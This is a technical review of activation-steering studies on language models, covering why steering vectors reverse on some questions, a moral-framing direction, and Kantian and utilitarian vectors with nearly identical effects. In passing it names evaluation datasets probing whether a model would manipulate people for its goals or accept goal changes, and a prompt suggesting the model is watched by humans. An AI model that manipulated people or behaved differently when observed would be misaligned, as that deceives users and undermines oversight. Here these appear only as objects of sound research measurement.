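The small example from the opening section has high agreement. If we pair its harmful and harmless acts in order, the differences are (3, 4), (3, 2) and (3, 6). Their mean is (3, 4), and their cosines with it are 1.00, 0.94 and 0.98. If the differences were instead (4, 3), (3, −4) and (−4, 4), the mean would be (1, 1) and the cosines would be 0.99, −0.14 and 0, which average 0.28. The mean vector would then point in almost the same direction as the first difference, slightly against the second, and at right angles to the third.

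Low agreement should produce reversals for the following reason. As in the earlier approximation for small pushes, a small dose λ changes the logit difference on question i by about

λ (gᵢ · s),

where gᵢ, the direction of fastest rise, can differ from question to question. If moving from the unwanted to the wanted answer's state makes the wanted answer more likely, gᵢ should point roughly the same way as Δᵢ. The sign of the effect is then the sign of the cosine between Δᵢ and s. When most cosines are close to 1, nearly every question responds as intended. When they average 0.28, some are likely to be negative, and for those close to zero, details that have nothing to do with the behaviour can decide the sign.

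The assumption about gᵢ may fail. The original recipe takes Δᵢ from the answer token, when the choice is already in the text, but steering happens one step earlier, while the model is choosing. Braun notes that these two steps may require different computations.

Disagreement also shortens the vector, because opposed differences cancel when averaged. The average length of the differences is 1.02 times the length of their mean in the first set above and 3.7 times in the second. This ratio is always at least 1. In Braun's datasets, it is around 2 for the behaviours that steer best and above 4 for those that steer worst. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the agreement would be one divided by the ratio, or about 0.5 for the best behaviours and less than 0.25 for the worst. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the vector only roughly fits the typical question even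 where steering works well.

The individual lengths, by contrast, vary little around their average in every dataset. If questions needed pushes of very different sizes, the lengths should vary more. The problem therefore seems to come much more from the direction of the push than from its size.

The second warning sign is poor separation between the two classes of answer. Braun and colleagues project every training state onto the line through the two class means and compute

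d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

the distance between the means divided by a typical standard deviation. In the small example, the scores of the harmful and harmless acts have means of 7.8 and 2.8 and sample variances of 1.48 and 0.52, so d′ is exactly 5. If the standard deviations were five times as large, d′ would be 1, and in two bell-shaped groups about 31% of the states would lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. A state's position along the line would then be a poor guide to the answer it encodes, and we would have little reason to expect a shift along the line to change the answer in a consistent way.

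Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ both correlate with a larger average effect and fewer reversed questions. The two measures also correlate with each other, so they aren't independent explanations. Researchers can compute both from the training data before steering the model.

### How far one straight direction can go

Adding a vector moves every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. Braun argues that this is too simple for many behaviours. If the shift needed to turn the unwanted answer into the wanted one differs between questions, no single vector can match all the shifts, and their mean is only the best compromise. On this view, the unreliability comes from how the model represents the behaviour, and better training prompts can't remove it.

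The experiment with the seven prompt types supports part of this argument. Vectors from different prompt types often point in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they succeed and fail on largely the same datasets. Tan and colleagues' comparison of models is also consistent with the argument. Some behaviours are hard to steer in both Llama and Qwen, and the two models' steerability across datasets has a rank correlation of 0.77, even though they differ in size, architecture and training data.

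Single questions respond less consistently than datasets. Braun finds that the effects of two vectors on the same questions are sometimes only weakly related. The effects of the vectors made from five worked examples have negative rank correlations with those of many other vectors, so the questions that respond best to one vector tend to respond worse to another. If the representation of the behaviour alone determined which questions reverse, the same ones should reverse with every vector, so some of the reversals must depend on how the vector was made.

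High agreement doesn't guarantee reliable steering either. Adding an instruction to the training prompts makes the differences agree much more closely. For the two prompt types with an instruction but no attached answer, ten pairs of prompts were enough in most datasets to give nearly the same vector as the full data (cosine above 0.95). But these vectors steered no more reliably than the rest. This may be because every positive prompt contains one instruction and every negative prompt contains its opposite, so the differences have a large part in common whether or not that part has anything to do with the behaviour. Agreement can therefore separate good datasets from bad ones when the prompt type is fixed, but still mislead when the prompt type changes. The same caution applies to moral vectors built from instructions, such as the Kantian and utilitarian vectors of Xu and Sun.

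Braun also looked for better straight directions, using logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the spread of each class. Along these directions, the two classes of answer no longer overlap, even in a dataset that steers badly. But the test uses 1,000 training states in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and with fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups, no matter how one assigns the labels. The separation therefore doesn't show that a good direction exists and that averaging fails to find it. Separating held-out states would be much better evidence.

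The link between the warning signs and reversals is also only a correlation, as Braun acknowledges. A coherent representation of a behaviour might cause high agreement, good separation and reliable steering. To test this, researchers would have to change how a model represents a behaviour while keeping everything else about the model fixed, which nobody can currently do.

### The moral datasets

A few of the datasets concern morality. Three test whether the model subscribes to utilitarianism, average utilitarianism (which values average rather than total well-being) or deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules). Others test whether it thinks abortion should be illegal, whether it accepts physical force for benevolent ends, and whether it would manipulate people to reach its goals.

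Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun gives a reversal rate for these moral datasets or discusses them as a group. Tan and colleagues plot the spread of slopes for all 40 datasets, including the moral ones, but analyze the collection as a whole. The overall range is 3 to 50%, so a moral vector might reverse on almost no questions or on half of them. The average of about a third is only a reasonable first guess for a vector built in the same way.

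Even exact figures would be narrow in scope. The deontology dataset tests whether the model agrees with statements about moral rules, not how it judges a case in which keeping a promise would hurt someone. A vector could make a model describe itself as a deontologist without changing its verdicts on cases, or it could change the verdicts in only some cases. Many of these datasets also use "Yes" and "No" as answers, so the bias described above could affect their results.

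The vectors in the moral experiments, unlike these, don't contain the difference between an attached "(A)" and an attached "(B)", because Yu and colleagues compare scenes and Shi compares two framings of a question. This removes one known source of problems from the vector but not from the readout, which still depends on the model's raw scores for particular words or numbers. Reversals also occur with moral vectors. In Shi's experiment, rule-framed and consequence-framed questions shift in opposite directions.

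### Where steering holds up

Steering is fairly dependable for the behaviours that respond best to it. In the dataset on accepting a neutral change of goals, the slopes form a single cluster around a high median, and in at least one dataset only 3% of the questions respond in the opposite direction. Someone who wants to steer one behaviour needs to know the figure for that behaviour, because a poor average over 36 others doesn't show that steering will fail for it.

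Good vectors also tend to work after moderate changes to the prompt. Tan and colleagues built vectors from plain questions and applied them after adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They also tested cases where the user's message contradicted the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Vectors that steered well under the original prompt mostly still did so under the new ones, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering was somewhat weaker on average under the new prompts, and for several behaviours the vector failed after reasonable changes of wording.

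Transfer was better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. The relation was weak, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the gap in behaviour and transfer quality. It is still inconvenient, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do, which is when transfer tends to be worse.

Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, which may also exaggerate the problem. Free-text answers would eliminate reversals caused by a vector making one option letter more likely, though other causes might take their place. Tan and colleagues note that earlier work found a broad correlation between multiple-choice and free-text results. But that is a correlation between averages, so different inputs could still reverse in the two formats.

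Better-built interventions might reverse less often. One option is to replace the fixed push with a rule that depends on the hidden state it receives:

h′ = Wh + b,

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both fitted to the training data. Ordinary steering is the special case in which W leaves h unchanged. A suitable W can move two questions in different directions, which no single vector can do. The price is that W contains millions of numbers, and with a few hundred training questions it may fit their accidents and fail on new ones. Braun describes several methods of this kind but doesn't test them, and is unsure whether the findings on fixed vectors apply to them.

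Averaging several vectors takes less work and could help because different vectors reverse different questions. At small doses, the averaged vector's effect is the average of the individual effects. If one vector moves a question by −0.5 and two others move it by 0.8 and 0.6, their average moves it by 0.3. This would help only where most of the vectors move a question in the intended direction, and it would do little for behaviours that every vector steers badly.

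Choosing behaviours with high agreement and high d′ would also reduce the number of reversals. But both measures describe a whole dataset, so a researcher can use them to judge that a behaviour's vector will probably fail on many questions, though not to identify those questions. The only way to find them in these experiments is to run the model with and without steering and compare the results with the desired answer, which requires knowing that answer in advance.

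## A direction for rule-framed and consequence-framed questions

The hidden states of three models clearly separate Shi's two framings of a moral question, one that cites a rule and one that points to outcomes. Adding the direction that separates them shifts a model's verdicts substantially, but removing it changes almost nothing. The direction can therefore influence moral answers, but it is unclear whether the model relies on it. The direction may also track only the wording that signals a style of moral reasoning, rather than the style itself.

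### Framing crossed with the answer

Each item is a short scenario followed by a question about whether an act is acceptable. Rule-framed questions include a norm to judge the act by, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals. Consequence-framed questions ask for a judgment "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The scenarios and correct answers come from three published benchmarks (ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101).

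Within each framing, half the items are permissive, Shi's term for items whose correct answer is "acceptable", and half are prohibitive, with the correct answer "unacceptable". Each of the four resulting groups has 180 training items and 60 test items. This balance matters because if most rule-framed questions had the answer "unacceptable", a direction for rules would also be a direction for prohibition. However, the items are balanced only across the dataset as a whole. Some benchmarks supplied more of one framing than the other, so a framing direction may partly reflect which benchmark an item came from.

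At each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Shi trained one probe to predict the framing and another to predict the correct answer. The probes' weights give a framing direction and an answer direction.

### Two nearly uncorrelated directions

In Qwen, an item's position along the framing direction correlates at 0.899 with its framing and 0.025 with its correct answer. Its position along the answer direction correlates at 0.022 with its framing and 0.856 with its correct answer. The two positions correlate at 0.030 with each other, and results are similar in the other two models. This rules out a single scale of strictness with rules and prohibitions at one end and outcomes and permissions at the other.

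The near-zero correlation between positions is weaker evidence that the model handles framing and verdict separately. Framing and answer are uncorrelated in the dataset by design, so any two probes that read them accurately must give nearly uncorrelated scores. A dataset that varied language and topic independently would produce the same pattern. Shi also calls the directions orthogonal, but that depends on the angle between the vectors, which the study doesn't report and which can't be read from the correlation between positions. The angle determines how much steering along one direction also moves the model along the other.

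Shi also tested whether order matters by adding one vector at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then swapping them. The swap changed the logit difference by 0.719 on average, compared with 0.915 for 100 pairs of random vectors. Shi takes the smaller change as a sign of independent pathways and reports p < 0.0001. But the result lies at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, so about eight of them were at least as insensitive to order, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08.

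The answer probe identifies the correct answer to all 240 test items, although Qwen answers only 61.3% of them correctly. Qwen may compute the correct answer and then fail to use it, or the probe may rely on some feature of how the items were written. The second explanation is hard to rule out because Shi compares only the framing probe with classifiers based on words.

### What the push does to verdicts

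Shi lists a rise of 2.03 in the logit difference for rule-framed permissive items and a fall of 0.64 for consequence-framed permissive ones. The appendix gives a dose of +60 for the first and −60 for the second, so the pushes were in opposite directions, although the main results seem to show a single push.

At +60, the average shift over all permissive items is +2.24. The two framings have equal numbers of items, so the average shift for the consequence-framed ones must be about +2.46. These figures are consistent with Shi's statement that a push of +60 raises the logit difference in all four groups.

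Other results do conflict with that statement. Shi also applied the same vector at the same dose at each layer from 6 to 15. The table compares the figures for layer 10, which both experiments include.

| Group | Main results, +60 | Main results, −60 | Layer comparison, +60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-framed, permissive | +2.03 | not given | −1.08 |
| Rule-framed, prohibitive | +2.88 | not given | −0.08 |
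| Consequence-framed, permissive | about +2.46 (inferred) | −0.64 | +0.92 |
| Consequence-framed, prohibitive | not given | −1.38 | +1.21 |

In the layer comparison, the push lowers the logit difference for rule-framed items and raises it for consequence-framed ones. It raises the difference for all four groups only at layers 6 and 7. At all ten layers, the shift for rule-framed permissive items is 1.9 to 2.9 lower than the shift for consequence-framed ones. In the main results, this gap is only about 0.4.

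Shi doesn't explain the difference, which affects how to interpret the vector. If the layer comparison is right, the same push has opposite effects on the two framings, and the vector is anti-steerable on one of them. If the main results are right, the vector mostly makes the model more accepting. Shi is also inconsistent about the sign. Shi describes +60 as a push towards consequences when discussing the layers, but attributes the general rise in acceptance to a learned association between rule framing and permissive judgments. That association could not explain the rise if +60 pushes the model away from rule framing.

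The main results also suggest that the response is nonlinear. For consequence-framed permissive items, a push of +60 raises the logit difference by about 2.46, while a push of −60 lowers it by 0.64. A linear response would give shifts of equal size. The average of the two observed shifts, +0.91, is the part of the effect that does not depend on the direction of the push.

In the main results, the answer direction, which tracks the correct answer, does shift verdicts on the two framings in opposite directions. At +60, it raises verdicts on rule-framed permissive items by 1.11 and lowers those on consequence-framed permissive items by 0.41, an average rise of 0.35. Its effect is larger at −60, but it still moves verdicts on permissive items by only 1.11 on average, half as far as the framing direction moves them at +60.

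For comparison, Shi steered with two random vectors at a dose of 40. They changed the logit difference by an average of 0.78 and 0.64, ignoring sign, while the framing direction changed it by 1.72, which Shi reports as about 2.3 times the random effect. The framing direction is therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but two random vectors are too few to show how widely such effects vary. A larger comparison was feasible, since the test of order used 100 random pairs. A better control would also measure whether random vectors create a gap between the framings, as the framing direction is supposed to do.

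Steering raised overall accuracy from 61.3% to 65.0%, a net gain of nine items out of 240. Eight of those nine came from consequence-framed permissive items, where correct verdicts rose from 11 to 19 out of 60. A general push towards "acceptable" would have the same effect, since the model wrongly rejects most of those items.

All these steering figures come from Qwen. Shi reports the same qualitative effects in Llama, but without figures. The two directions can also be read in Mistral, but Shi reports no steering results for that model.

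### Ten conflict pairs

Shi's main argument against a general push towards acceptance comes from ten pairs of hand-written questions. The questions in each pair share a scenario, but their framings call for opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and two patients, a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving the dose to the older patient is acceptable under a first-come rule, but unacceptable given that the child would gain about 60 more years of life.

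A push of +60 raised accuracy on the ten rule-framed questions from 0.4 to 0.7 by changing three verdicts. Accuracy on the ten consequence-framed questions stayed at 0.8. Their logit difference rose by an average of 2.61, but no verdict changed. (This rise matches the main results better than the layer comparison.) Shi argues that a general push towards acceptance would have changed verdicts in both groups.

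That doesn't follow, because the two groups may start at different distances from the threshold. Suppose a rule-framed question starts at −1.5 and a consequence-framed one at −4. A rise of 2.6 takes them to 1.1 and −1.4, so only the first verdict changes. If the other pairs resemble the doctor's case, this change corrects an error, and the accuracy figures look the same as in the experiment. Shi suggests that the consequence-framed verdicts were too confident to change. The unsteered logit difference of each question would show whether this is right.

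The samples are also very small. Shi gives 95% intervals of 0.35 to 0.91 for the steered accuracy on rule-framed questions and 0.48 to 0.96 on consequence-framed ones, and acknowledges that they are wide. The rule-framed interval includes the unsteered accuracy of 0.4. If steering were equally likely to change a verdict in either group, three changes would all fall in the same group about one time in five.

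### Reasoning style or wording

Shi tested the framing probe on 32 questions with new wording, including the conflict pairs. The probe correctly identified the framing of 19 (0.594), while a hand-written keyword list identified 24 (0.750). A classifier trained on single words from the original questions got 16 right, and one trained on word pairs got 14.

Shi claims only that the probe captures more than the word statistics of its training questions, citing its 0.156 lead in accuracy over the word-pair classifier. Its lead over the single-word classifier is 0.094, or three questions. With only 32 questions, the 95% interval for the probe's accuracy runs from about 0.42 to 0.74, so the probe may be no better than guessing. Shi correctly points out that the keyword list has an advantage, because a question must contain some words that signal its framing. But if the framing consists of such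 words, a direction may have little else to represent.

A test on held-out benchmarks also suggests that the probe relies on a question's opening words. Shi trained the probe on all but one source and tested it on the source left out. Accuracy was between 0.90 and 1.00 for three sources and 0.517 for the fourth, the deontology part of ETHICS, where questions of both framings open with the same words. However, the framings in this source are also hard to tell apart by meaning, which could also explain the low accuracy. One asks whether an excuse justifies setting a rule aside, and the other asks whether circumstances make the act acceptable despite a general prohibition.

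If the direction represented a style of reasoning, the hidden state's position along it should also predict how the model reasons when the question favours neither framing. Shi gave Qwen neutral prompts and compared this position with the style of reasoning the model then used. The correlation was −0.056 (p = 0.79). These figures imply about 25 prompts, which would leave a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.44 and 0.35. The experiment therefore excludes a strong link but not a modest one.

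Shi accordingly claims only that models are sensitive to framing, while Xu and Sun test the stronger idea with their Kantian and utilitarian vectors.

### Why removal might have no effect

Shi removed each direction from Qwen's hidden state at layer 10 and found almost no selective effect on its judgments. Shi attributes this to redundant encoding, meaning that the model stores the same information in several places, so removing one copy has little effect. Shi therefore claims that the direction is sufficient to shift judgments, but not that it is necessary.

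The explanation is possible in principle. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares such a model to an OR gate, where turning on either of two inputs switches on the output, but turning one off changes nothing if the other is still on. A model can also have backup components that act only when the usual ones fail. These backups seem to be imperfect, since one study the paper cites found that they compensate for about 70% of the loss. If the framing direction had such backups, removing it should still show about 30% of its contribution.

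Deleting a component can also fail to change the verdict when no backup component takes over. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves for a simplified network that copying in a component's activity from another input measures something different from deleting it. Suppose two components each add 4 to the verdict score on an acceptable act and subtract 1 on an unacceptable one. On an unacceptable act, the score is −2. If we copy in one component's activity from the acceptable act, the score becomes 4 − 1 = 3 and the verdict changes. If we delete that component instead, the score becomes −1 and the verdict stays the same, even though the model uses both components. Copying moves the score by 5, the difference between the component's contributions on the two acts, while deletion moves it by 1, the size of its contribution on the present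 act.

A similar difference in size may explain Shi's result. Removing a direction is the same as steering with a dose of

α = −(h · v),

which depends on where the hidden state already lies. In Qwen, the state has a length of about 430 and 3,584 dimensions, so its position along a random direction is typically about 430 / √3584 ≈ 7 in size. If its position along the framing direction is similar, removal moves the state by 7, whereas steering moved it by 60. A push of 7 might do very little whether or not the model uses the direction. Shi doesn't report the positions, so it is unclear how large the removal was.

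The steering dose may also be unusually large for this direction. Shi found that 94.2% of the individual numbers lay within three standard deviations of their means after steering. In a bell-shaped distribution, 99.7% would, so the push produced about twenty times as many outliers as expected. These figures don't show whether 60 is within the range that ordinary questions cover along the framing direction.

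One could resolve the question of size by moving each rule-framed item to the average position of the consequence-framed items along the direction, and vice versa. This keeps the push within the normal range. If the model uses the direction to process framing, the verdict should shift about as much as when someone rewrites the question in the other framing. Shi rewrote 60 consequence-framed questions as rule-framed ones and found shifts comparable in size to those from steering. But steering and rewriting could produce similar shifts through different mechanisms. If they share a mechanism, removing the direction while the model processes the rewritten questions should cancel the effect of the rewriting.

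Removing a direction at a single layer is a weak test, because the words that set the framing are still in the prompt and attention heads after layer 10 can bring the information back from earlier tokens. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of answers that derail, avoids this problem by removing a direction at every layer. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of most answers. Removing a direction can therefore have a large effect, and a random control can show that the effect is specific to that direction. Reblitz-Richardson's removal of foundation directions was also selective but lacked that control.

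Redundant encoding could explain any failed removal, so it needs its own test. After removing the framing direction, a researcher could train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe can read the framing. This would show how many other copies there are. The researcher could then remove all those other copies and leave only Shi's direction. If it carries a copy that the model uses, the framing should still affect the verdicts, and removing this last direction should end the effect. If the effect disappears before the last removal, the model wasn't using the direction.

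Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a vector with this kind of support as a control handle. To treat it as a variable in the model's own computation, they would also want it to transfer to new kinds of text and act on a narrow target. Shi's direction has mixed results on transfer, and it affects acceptance in general, so its target may not be narrow.

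### Vectors for stable reasoning

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, built another set of moral vectors. They had models answer moral questions in four written steps. A second model divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step, and the theory with the most points counted as dominant. To get the steering vector, they took the average hidden state for answers with the same dominant theory throughout and subtracted the average for answers that switched. It is therefore a vector for consistency, even though they named each version after a theory and steered with the utilitarian one.

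Huang and colleagues used the vector in two ways. First, without generating new text, they added it to stored hidden states at 14 layers, with 30 answers per layer, and used a probe to estimate how often the dominant theory would then change. The largest estimated reductions in how often it changed were 6.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 6, and 8.9% in Qwen2.5-72B, at layer 1. They treat these as upper bounds because the later layers did not process the altered states. The 6.7% figure amounts to about two steps across the 30 answers.

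In the second experiment, they added the vector while the models generated text, at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, where probes detected the ethical theories best. They then compared accuracy on questions where the unsteered model had kept to one theory with accuracy on questions where it had switched. In Qwen, the first group's lead in accuracy grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points. In Llama, it fell from 1.3 points to −4.1 at a smaller dose and was −0.2 at the largest. With about 200 questions in one group and 300 in the other, each lead has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance alone could produce these changes.

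Accuracy rose by about ten points in both Qwen groups at a dose of 4, but the vector may not be the cause. Huang and colleagues steered compressed 4-bit versions of the models and compared them with uncompressed, unsteered ones. Running the compressed models without steering would separate the effect of steering from that of compression, but they did not have the computing time.

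## Kantian and utilitarian vectors that have the same effect

Xu and Sun find that steering vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics change a model's answers in nearly the same way, although asking for the two theories in the prompt produces sharply different answers. The two vectors mostly represent a request to apply some moral theory and contain little about which one. The finding is secure for weak steering. With stronger steering, the vectors' effects differ somewhat more, but still far less than the prompts' effects do.

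### Why a random vector is too weak a control

Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, while act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. The two theories often recommend the same act for different reasons. A Kantian may refuse to lie to a friend because lying uses the friend as a tool, while a utilitarian may refuse because the lie would do more harm than good. Steering a model with a vector for either theory should therefore change the reasons it gives, even when its decision stays the same.

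Xu and Sun subtract a neutral request that mentions no ethical theory, so each vector contains both the request for a theory and the choice of a specific one. Either may change the answer when the vector is added, which makes adding it what philosophers of causation call a fat-handed intervention. A random vector contains neither, so even if a Kantian vector raises the Kantian score more than a random one does, the cause may be a general push towards ethical theorising.

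Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 on how far they apply each theory, and four invented conditions give these averages.

| Vector added | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Kantian | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Utilitarian | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The Kantian vector raises the utilitarian score more than the utilitarian vector does, so both vectors push towards the same kind of answer, and the Kantian vector pushes harder. Each looks successful when judged only on its own score, where the Kantian vector beats the random one by 0.21 and the utilitarian vector beats it by 0.08.

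### The competing-target test

The competing-target test uses the rival theory's vector as the control. With Y_K and Y_U for the two scores, and v_K and v_U for the two vectors, the specificity of each vector is

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)  and  Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K).

In the example, these terms are 0.10 and −0.08, and their average is 0.01. Xu and Sun report the average because a vector that is stronger in general inflates one term and deflates the other. The two errors cancel completely when the extra strength affects both scores equally.

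They built the vectors from 64 dilemmas in two public benchmarks, MoReBench and MoralChoice, using Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They computed each vector in three ways (a difference of means, a principal component and a logistic probe) and added it at layer 20 of 32 while the model answered eight new dilemmas. They later repeated the main set-up on 24 more. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer separately for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. For each theory, it gave up to two points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the case, and supporting the conclusion with it. The score is the total divided by six.

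An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. With only eight dilemmas, it may miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that two vectors are the same. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and requires the data to exclude that. Xu and Sun set the threshold at 1/12, which is half a point on the judge's scale and the smallest gain they would call useful. They resampled the dilemmas 10,000 times to get a 95% upper confidence bound on the average specificity. If the bound is below 1/12, the vectors count as equivalent for practical purposes. An estimate of 0.03 with a bound of 0.05 passes, while an estimate of 0.02 with a bound of 0.09 is inconclusive. As a check on the resampling, a second test on the signs of the eight values must give the same result.

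### What prompts and vectors do

The prompting rows in the table use the same formula, with two instructions in place of the two vectors. The identical answers come from the first eight dilemmas.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Prompt names and defines it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Vectors at dose 3, all 32 dilemmas | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
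| Upper bound for these vectors | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Identical answers at dose 1.5 | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Identical answers at dose 3 | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Prompting separates the Kantian and utilitarian theories by 0.75 to almost 1 point, where 1 is the maximum. In the main experiment, the difference between the two vectors' effects stays below the margin of 1/12 for all eighteen combinations of model, recipe and dose, and the highest upper bound is 0.05.

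Many matched pairs of Kantian and utilitarian vectors also produce the same answer word for word. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these answers differ from the unsteered one, so the two vectors changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of the identical answers match the unsteered answer. Identical answers are useful evidence because any judge that gives the same text the same score must score them equally. But they prove little on their own about the average difference in scores. If 31% of pairs are identical, the other 69% could still differ by a full point each.

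The small doses make equivalence easier to obtain than it looks, because vectors that hardly change the scores can't differ much in how they change them. The largest dose was at most half the natural norm, and the total change in the two scores was below 1/12 in 14 of the 15 cases where Xu and Sun examined it.

Their experiments with stronger pushes are therefore more informative. At the natural norm, the average specificity was 0.03 in Llama and 0.02 in OLMo and Qwen, but the upper bound was low enough to exclude the 1/12 margin only in Llama. At twice the natural norm, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. OLMo's 0.14 exceeds the margin but is only about a sixth of what prompting achieves. The utilitarian vector still lowered OLMo's utilitarian score, and the pair counts as specific because the Kantian vector lowered it further. The answers had also lost more coherence or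 accuracy than Xu and Sun's limits allow. The word "interchangeable" in the paper's title is accurate for small pushes but slightly too strong for large ones.

The vectors were also applied at other layers. Of 24 combinations of model, layer and dose, one reached the margin (0.09, in Llama at layer 26), and the layers around it did not.

Some of these vectors would have passed a more conventional evaluation. On the four development dilemmas, three combinations raised the score for their own theory by 0.09 or 0.10 and beat random vectors without harming the text. On the eight held-out dilemmas, the same three lowered that score by 0.02 to 0.07. So part of the apparent success came from selecting the best combinations on very few dilemmas.

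### How far to trust the judge

No human scored the answers, but the judge model passed several purpose-built checks. It gave no credit for applying a theory when an answer only named one, reasoned about a different case, or reversed a Kantian argument. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored a fixed subset of 720 answers from each tested model and put every set of vectors it scored in the same class as the first judge had.

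However, the two judges' individual Kantian scores correlate only weakly, at 0.34, 0.23 and 0.22 in the three models, compared with 0.68, 0.63 and 0.43 for the utilitarian scores. The second judge's Kantian scores average 0.26 to 0.39 lower, three to five times the margin. A constant offset cancels in the specificity formula because the same judge scores both vectors' answers, but noise doesn't cancel in the same way. A judge that barely detects Kantian reasoning could therefore miss a real difference.

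One published example suggests that the first judge scores generously. OLMo had to decide whether a teacher who suspects a student of cheating should follow school policy or falsify evidence. The unsteered answer described following policy as ethical and fair and noted that falsified evidence could harm an innocent student. It scored 0.83 for both theories, although it states no Kantian principle and weighs no overall welfare. Asking for Kantian reasoning mostly lowered the utilitarian score, which fell to zero, while the Kantian score rose to 1.00. The two steering vectors left both scores at 0.83.

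When ordinary answers score high on both theories, a vector has little room to raise the score for its own theory, so it must lower the other score to look specific. Prompts do this very well because the model usually follows an instruction to use only one theory. This is a demanding standard for a steering vector, but a fair one if the vector is meant to replace the prompt. The scores also cover only the reasons in an answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors change decisions when the two theories disagree.

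### The geometry of the two vectors

Any two vectors can be split into what they share and what separates them:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2,  d = (v_K − v_U)/2,

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. If both vectors have length one and their cosine is c, then

‖s‖² = (1 + c)/2  and  ‖d‖² = (1 − c)/2.

If the Kantian vector v_K and the utilitarian vector v_U have a cosine of c = 0.875, their shared part has 93.75% of each vector's squared length and the specific part has 6.25%. In two dimensions, v_K could be (0.968, 0.25) and v_U (0.968, −0.25). Steering with a strength of 4 along either vector then moves the hidden state by 3.87 in the shared direction and by only 1 in the direction that distinguishes the theories. Xu and Sun measured average cosines of 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so the specific part has 5 to 8% of the squared length in these models.

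Moving the instruction changes the vector more than switching the moral theory does. Vectors that differ only in whether the instruction came before or after the dilemma have average cosine similarities of 0.72, 0.70 and 0.84 in the three models, which are lower than those between vectors that differ only in the theory.

Moral concepts don't always overlap this much. Reblitz-Richardson's foundation directions have an average cosine of 0.26, so by the same calculation, the difference between a typical pair accounts for 37% of the squared length. Reblitz-Richardson did not use instructions to derive those directions, so the way researchers set up the contrast may explain much of the gap between 0.26 and 0.9.

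### A request to apply some framework

The shared part, s, could represent ethical justification in general, a request to apply a framework, or merely the presence of extra text in the prompt. Xu and Sun recorded how other instructions change the hidden state, and their results make extra length an unlikely explanation. One instruction asked the model to apply an ethical framework without saying which, and another added a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions of the theories. At every layer of every model, s is closer to the change caused by the unspecified framework than to the change caused by the non-moral paragraph. Steering with the vector for the non-moral paragraph changed neither score. Vectors from prompts that only name a theory had much the same effect as vectors from full definitions.

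The vectors for virtue ethics and two kinds of social contract theory also share the component s, and the vectors for all five theories have pairwise cosines of at least 0.6. The component isn't specific to ethics, because the part that the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective have in common has a cosine of about 0.7 with s. This suggests that s represents a request to judge from some named standpoint, with ethical content making up the rest.

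When Xu and Sun added only the shared part, s, answers shifted towards the Kantian side in every model, by between a seventh and a third of the effect of prompting. Random vectors of the same length produced about a tenth of the effect of prompting, because any large disturbance tended to lower the utilitarian score and leave the Kantian score unchanged. The effect of s was clearly larger than that of a random vector only in OLMo. A researcher who compared answers steered with a Kantian vector to unsteered answers could easily mistake the shift that any large disturbance causes for evidence that the vector worked.

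*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* describes a similar pattern in 13 open-weight models and six moral systems. The systems have distinguishable directions, but the directions can replace one another when researchers intervene on the models. The paper attributes this to the directions all lying in a small subspace for endorsement, which concerns approval and disapproval more than requests. Both explanations could be right, because what vectors made from instructions have in common may differ from what vectors made from moral judgments have in common.

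### Steering with the difference alone

If s causes the problem, removing it and steering along d might fix it. Xu and Sun tried this with v_K − v_U, which equals 2d. Without rescaling, this vector produced about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector did. The comparison puts d at a slight disadvantage because the random vector was as long as v_K, which is about twice as long as v_K − v_U when the cosine between v_K and v_U is near 0.875.

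Larger pushes work better. Those within the limits on coherence and accuracy recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of prompting, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors of similar length. At eight times the natural size, the push recovered just under half of the effect in Llama and Qwen, but the text fell below the quality limits. In OLMo, the same push made every answer run on until it reached the maximum length.

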